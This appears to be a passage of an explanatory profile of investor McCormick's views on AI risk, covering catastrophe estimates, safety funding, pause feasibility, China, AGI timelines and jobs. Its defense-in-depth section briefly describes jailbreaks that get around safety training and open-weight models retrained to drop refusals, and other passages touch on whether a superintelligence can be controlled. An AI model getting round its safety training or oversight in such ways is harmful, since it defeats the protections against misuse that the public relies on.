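As of August 2026, Tech.eu (2026) listed Asymmetric as the fund's only European investment. Granted AI, an undated directory of grants, puts the fund's portfolio at 13 or more companies, but its examples include Transluce, a nonprofit with no shares to sell. According to the directory, Halcyon has also advised more than 100 people on career transitions and incubated 20 organizations, which have raised over $350 million. McCormick's own summary gives $300 million, and some of the difference may come from new funding rounds at companies he had already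 counted.

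## What McCormick argues about AI risk

McCormick's fullest public statement on AI risk is still his October 2025 interview on The Delphi Podcast. The more recent project list he and Ross Matican wrote for MATS covers the same dangers but does not revisit the arguments.

His main argument is that the world should put far more money and talent into AI safety. He reasons that people building advanced AI put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%, while the world spends at most a hundredth as much on preventing one as on making AI more capable. He said people could accept this without being "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and that those unmoved by the fate of society could support this work for themselves and their children.

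### Twenty percent and an asteroid

McCormick said that if someone asked 30 random people at Anthropic or OpenAI how likely AI is to have catastrophic consequences for society within a decade, the answers would vary a lot, but a typical one might be 20%. The podcast's host had heard roughly the same number at an Anthropic happy hour.

Some prominent people in the field give similar figures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10–25% from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–20% from computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, considers such a disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

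AI researchers as a whole are less worried than the lab staff McCormick imagines. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer among thousands of researchers in 2023 was a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, or 10% under one of four wordings. These answers are not directly comparable with McCormick's 20%, which also covers lesser catastrophes but only over the next ten years.

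McCormick asked listeners to imagine visiting an astronomer friend and seeing an asteroid through the telescope. The friend says astronomers at a conference would put the chance of a devastating impact at 10 or 20%. McCormick said anyone hearing this would want to alert the government and spend something like 10% of global GDP on the problem.

Astronomers can support such a number with measurements. In February 2025, they estimated about a 3% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032, then cut the estimate almost to zero within a week as they tracked its orbit. AI researchers have no comparable measurements, and Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives these probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

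But the case for spending more does not depend much on the exact size of the risk. Suppose a $10 billion program lowered the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, far less than rich countries often pay to save a life. The result is the same whether the risk started at 5% or 20%. The case depends more on whether the money would lower the risk, which is easier to do for the asteroid. NASA has already changed an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it, while AI researchers still disagree about what would make a superintelligence safe.

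### The spending gap

McCormick guessed that AI safety receives less than a hundredth of the funding that capabilities receive, and maybe a thousandth. Nobody keeps accounts that would settle this. *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* (Fritjofsson and Sellers, 2026) describes the fundraising of just four companies. A hundredth of that sum is about $1.9 billion, or about 50 times the size of UK AISI's £27 million Alignment Project.

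This makes McCormick's ratio believable, but the comparison is rough. Companies may spend the money they raise over several years, and the biggest unknown is how much the labs themselves spend on safety. The ratio also depends on what counts as safety work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably is both a safety measure and a product improvement, and McCormick's own fund invests in companies that sell safety as a way to get AI deployed. His ratio is most plausible if it counts only work aimed specifically at preventing catastrophes.

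Even if the gap were large, the field might not be able to use much more money right away. EA Funds, a grantmaker, argues that too few organizations are able to hire people and run projects. That fits McCormick's view that founders come first, and suggests that spending could not rise quickly without more founders.

He also mentioned "mission hedging", in which people invest in leading AI companies and give their gains to safety work. They would have the most to give if AI advanced quickly, when safety work might most need the money. But their investments could also help pay for the advances that worry them.

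### Between acceleration and a pause

Unlike an asteroid, AI is something people are building and could in principle stop building, which makes a pause an obvious response to a 20% chance of catastrophe. McCormick called both extremes of the debate "a little crazy". He named the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks as examples of people who want to build as fast as possible, and he put the campaign group Pause AI and people on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office at the other extreme.

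McCormick has a lot of sympathy for the first group. He likes progress studies, a movement to understand and speed up innovation that Tyler Cowen of Emergent Ventures started with Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. He reads science fiction and said it would be "crazy arrogant" to treat today's technology as the peak of human experience. But he thinks anyone developing a powerful technology should care about its risks, especially when the labs themselves publish lists of them.

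McCormick finds defensive acceleration, or d/acc, the label closest to his own position. The idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Vaccines and better masks are clear examples, but interpretability is less clear because a lab that understands its models better may also make them more capable.

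At the Halcyon retreat where leaders sorted themselves on a grid, McCormick saw good reasons to stand almost anywhere on it. Slowing down would give society time to prepare, but might let a dictatorship reach superintelligence first. A single owner of superintelligence could build a permanent surveillance state. Giving everyone a free model with dangerous abilities could cause chaos. He therefore prefers projects that would be useful in every part of the grid.

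*Converging Risks*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, takes a similar approach to uncertainty, recommending policies that work across a range of possible futures. Stockpiled masks pass this test easily, but the secure gigawatt data centers that Halcyon has backed do not. They protect models from theft, but they also add computing power, which people who want to slow AI development would rather avoid.

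### Whether a pause is possible

McCormick conceded that a pause might give the world time to prepare, but called it "totally not feasible". He did not think the United States would pass a law requiring one, and asked how anyone would then get China and other developers to stop. He also thought that money, military value and competition between labs meant the race would continue.

This is a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement in which each side stops only if the others do. Such an agreement would need a way to catch cheating, which is possible because training advanced AI takes huge data centers and chips that come mostly from Taiwan. The monitoring would be difficult, and might become harder if developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips. But Halcyon supports work that could help, including Lucid Computing's efforts to verify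 where chips are. A pause would be more feasible if such work succeeded.

Supporters of a halt also question whether winning the race would be worth much. In a May 2026 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that it makes sense to talk about controlling a superintelligence. If nobody can control it, a country gains little by building it first. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving told Tom Reed in June 2026 that the leading companies' plans for control could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. This uncertainty is a reason to want more time, even for someone who rejects a permanent halt.

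By the end of 2026, limits on AI had more support from people in power than McCormick's account suggested. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The same day, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

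Under both proposals, developers could continue up to an agreed limit and then wait for evidence that going further is safe. This suggests that they have options besides continuing and stopping, though neither proposal is a pause or binds China or anyone else. McCormick also took a middle position, that labs should advance while watching for danger, but he did not say what evidence should make a lab wait.

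### China and the balance of power

McCormick thinks whether the United States has to win the AI race depends on whether there will be a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself faster and faster. He put the threshold at the point where each unit of input produces more than one unit of output. If each unit of progress led to only half a unit more, the gains would shrink each round and total two units. If each unit led to more than one, the gains would grow each round, and the leader could gain a permanent lead. If AI does not reach that threshold, he expects a contest more like cybersecurity, which never ends.

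There is some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. This does not show that progress has passed McCormick's threshold, because a shortage of chips or slow experiments could still shrink the gains.

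When the host asked what winning would mean, McCormick suggested "ultimate deterrence", in which the leader's AI could attack a rival's AI systems and hold back their development. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage a country's AI projects before it could pull ahead, and compares this with the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike. If this is right, trying to win could provoke a conflict long before anyone had won.

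McCormick would prefer a stable balance among perhaps five or ten companies or governments with leading models, which he also compared to nuclear security. But a thief can copy a model's weights, unlike a warhead, so the balance would need very good security. It would also need some way to stop any member from taking a decisive lead.

### Defense in depth and biological weapons

Defense in depth means guarding against a danger at several points, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. McCormick gave the example of a pandemic virus. The first layer is a model's training data, from which some developers of biology models leave out information about viruses. Labs then employ red teams, people who try to get dangerous answers from a model so that the lab can train it not to give them. After release, a lab can watch for prompts that get around this training, known as jailbreaks, and remove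 the users responsible. The last layer, which does not involve AI, includes vaccines or antiviral drugs that scientists could develop quickly against a new virus, and stockpiles of N95 masks.

If each of these four layers stopped nine attempts in ten, and they failed independently, one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. But several can fail together. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it without a lab monitoring them and retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse. That removes two layers, so one attempt in 100 would succeed. McCormick worried about less careful developers for this reason. Masks work whichever model an attacker used.

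Cybersecurity specialists recommend a similar approach. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that experts think familiar security and policy measures can largely control the risks. McCormick said that AI was massively increasing the number of ways to break into companies and governments. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has put more emphasis on old weaknesses that AI is exposing, according to Starks (2026), in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. These two views are compatible, and both make basic security more urgent.

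McCormick overstated the evidence when he said the labs had shown that released models already made it easier for a relative amateur to create a pandemic virus. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that the models would give beginners serious help. Later in the interview McCormick was more careful, saying that an ordinary person with a laptop could not simply ask for a bioweapon and that the help might matter more to someone with scientific training.

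The best later test supports the careful version. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial does not rule out a small benefit, or a larger one for trained biologists, and it used models from around the time McCormick was speaking.

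Newer models are more capable. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic was judging its own products, and its judgments do not show that a novice could now carry out the laboratory work. But they make McCormick's concern more reasonable for the models of late 2026 than for those of 2025.

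### Three paths to AGI

McCormick described three possible paths to AGI without giving a date for it. He saw a "pretty good chance" that developers would reach it by scaling up their current methods with more chips, energy and data. On the second path, they would need a new kind of AI but would find it soon because so much money was going into the search. On the third, the missing idea would be so exotic that finding it would take a long time. He argued that even a 5% chance of the first path within 25 years would justify preparing now.

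So far events have favored the first path. Newcomer's *Rapid Improvements in Foundation Models Surprise Even the Optimists* reports a consensus among investors and executives at a 2026 conference that scaling still works. They have money at stake, but tests of AI agents also show fast progress. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

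That still falls short of AGI as McCormick defines it, because the index covers only remote projects and the model failed more than half of them. But he had said progress might stop at GPT-6, and by November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 and an improved version.

He also listed things that could slow AI down. Developers might run out of data, or be unable to build power plants and data centers fast enough. He expected neighbors to object to noise and higher electricity bills, as they since have. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

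Adoption was another obstacle. McCormick said AI had matched or beaten radiologists on some tasks for years, but hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hospitals have to trust a system, fit it into their routines and satisfy regulators, and he was right that this takes time. Even in December 2026, only a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. He thought a true superintelligence might not have to wait for people to adopt it, because it could earn its own money and design its own robots and power plants.

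### Jobs and warning disasters

McCormick thought AI could cause mass unemployment "really, really fast", with office workers at particular risk because language models are good at the kind of work they do. He expected people to adapt eventually, as they did to earlier technologies, but worried that jobs would disappear first and that the resulting anger would destabilize politics. He was unsure about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because many people also get meaning from their work.

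The slow spread of AI through businesses has given workers more time than McCormick feared. The jump in the *Remote Labor Index* is a reason not to expect much more time, because a company can hire an AI agent for a freelance project without reorganizing first.

McCormick used to think society would build AI quickly, suffer a small disaster (such as a four-day blackout on the East Coast), and then take safety seriously. He became less confident after a friend in biosecurity explained how partisan the subject had become during COVID.

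Claude Mythos tested this in 2026 almost as directly as a long blackout would have. In April, Anthropic limited access to a preview of the model because of its hacking ability. Founders Pledge, the donors' organization McCormick joined in 2018, found that dozens of AI safety groups then responded separately, duplicating work, missing opportunities and contradicting one another in public.

Governments did act on AI that year, though cautiously. In June, the White House ordered the creation of voluntary reviews for advanced models. Tarre (2026), in *White House AI order draws fresh cybersecurity scrutiny*, says this approach could leave gaps. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican in Congress, would go further. It includes incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Zvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. Support from both parties is a better sign than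 McCormick's experience with COVID would have led him to expect, but the bill may not pass, and voluntary reviews depend on the companies' cooperation.
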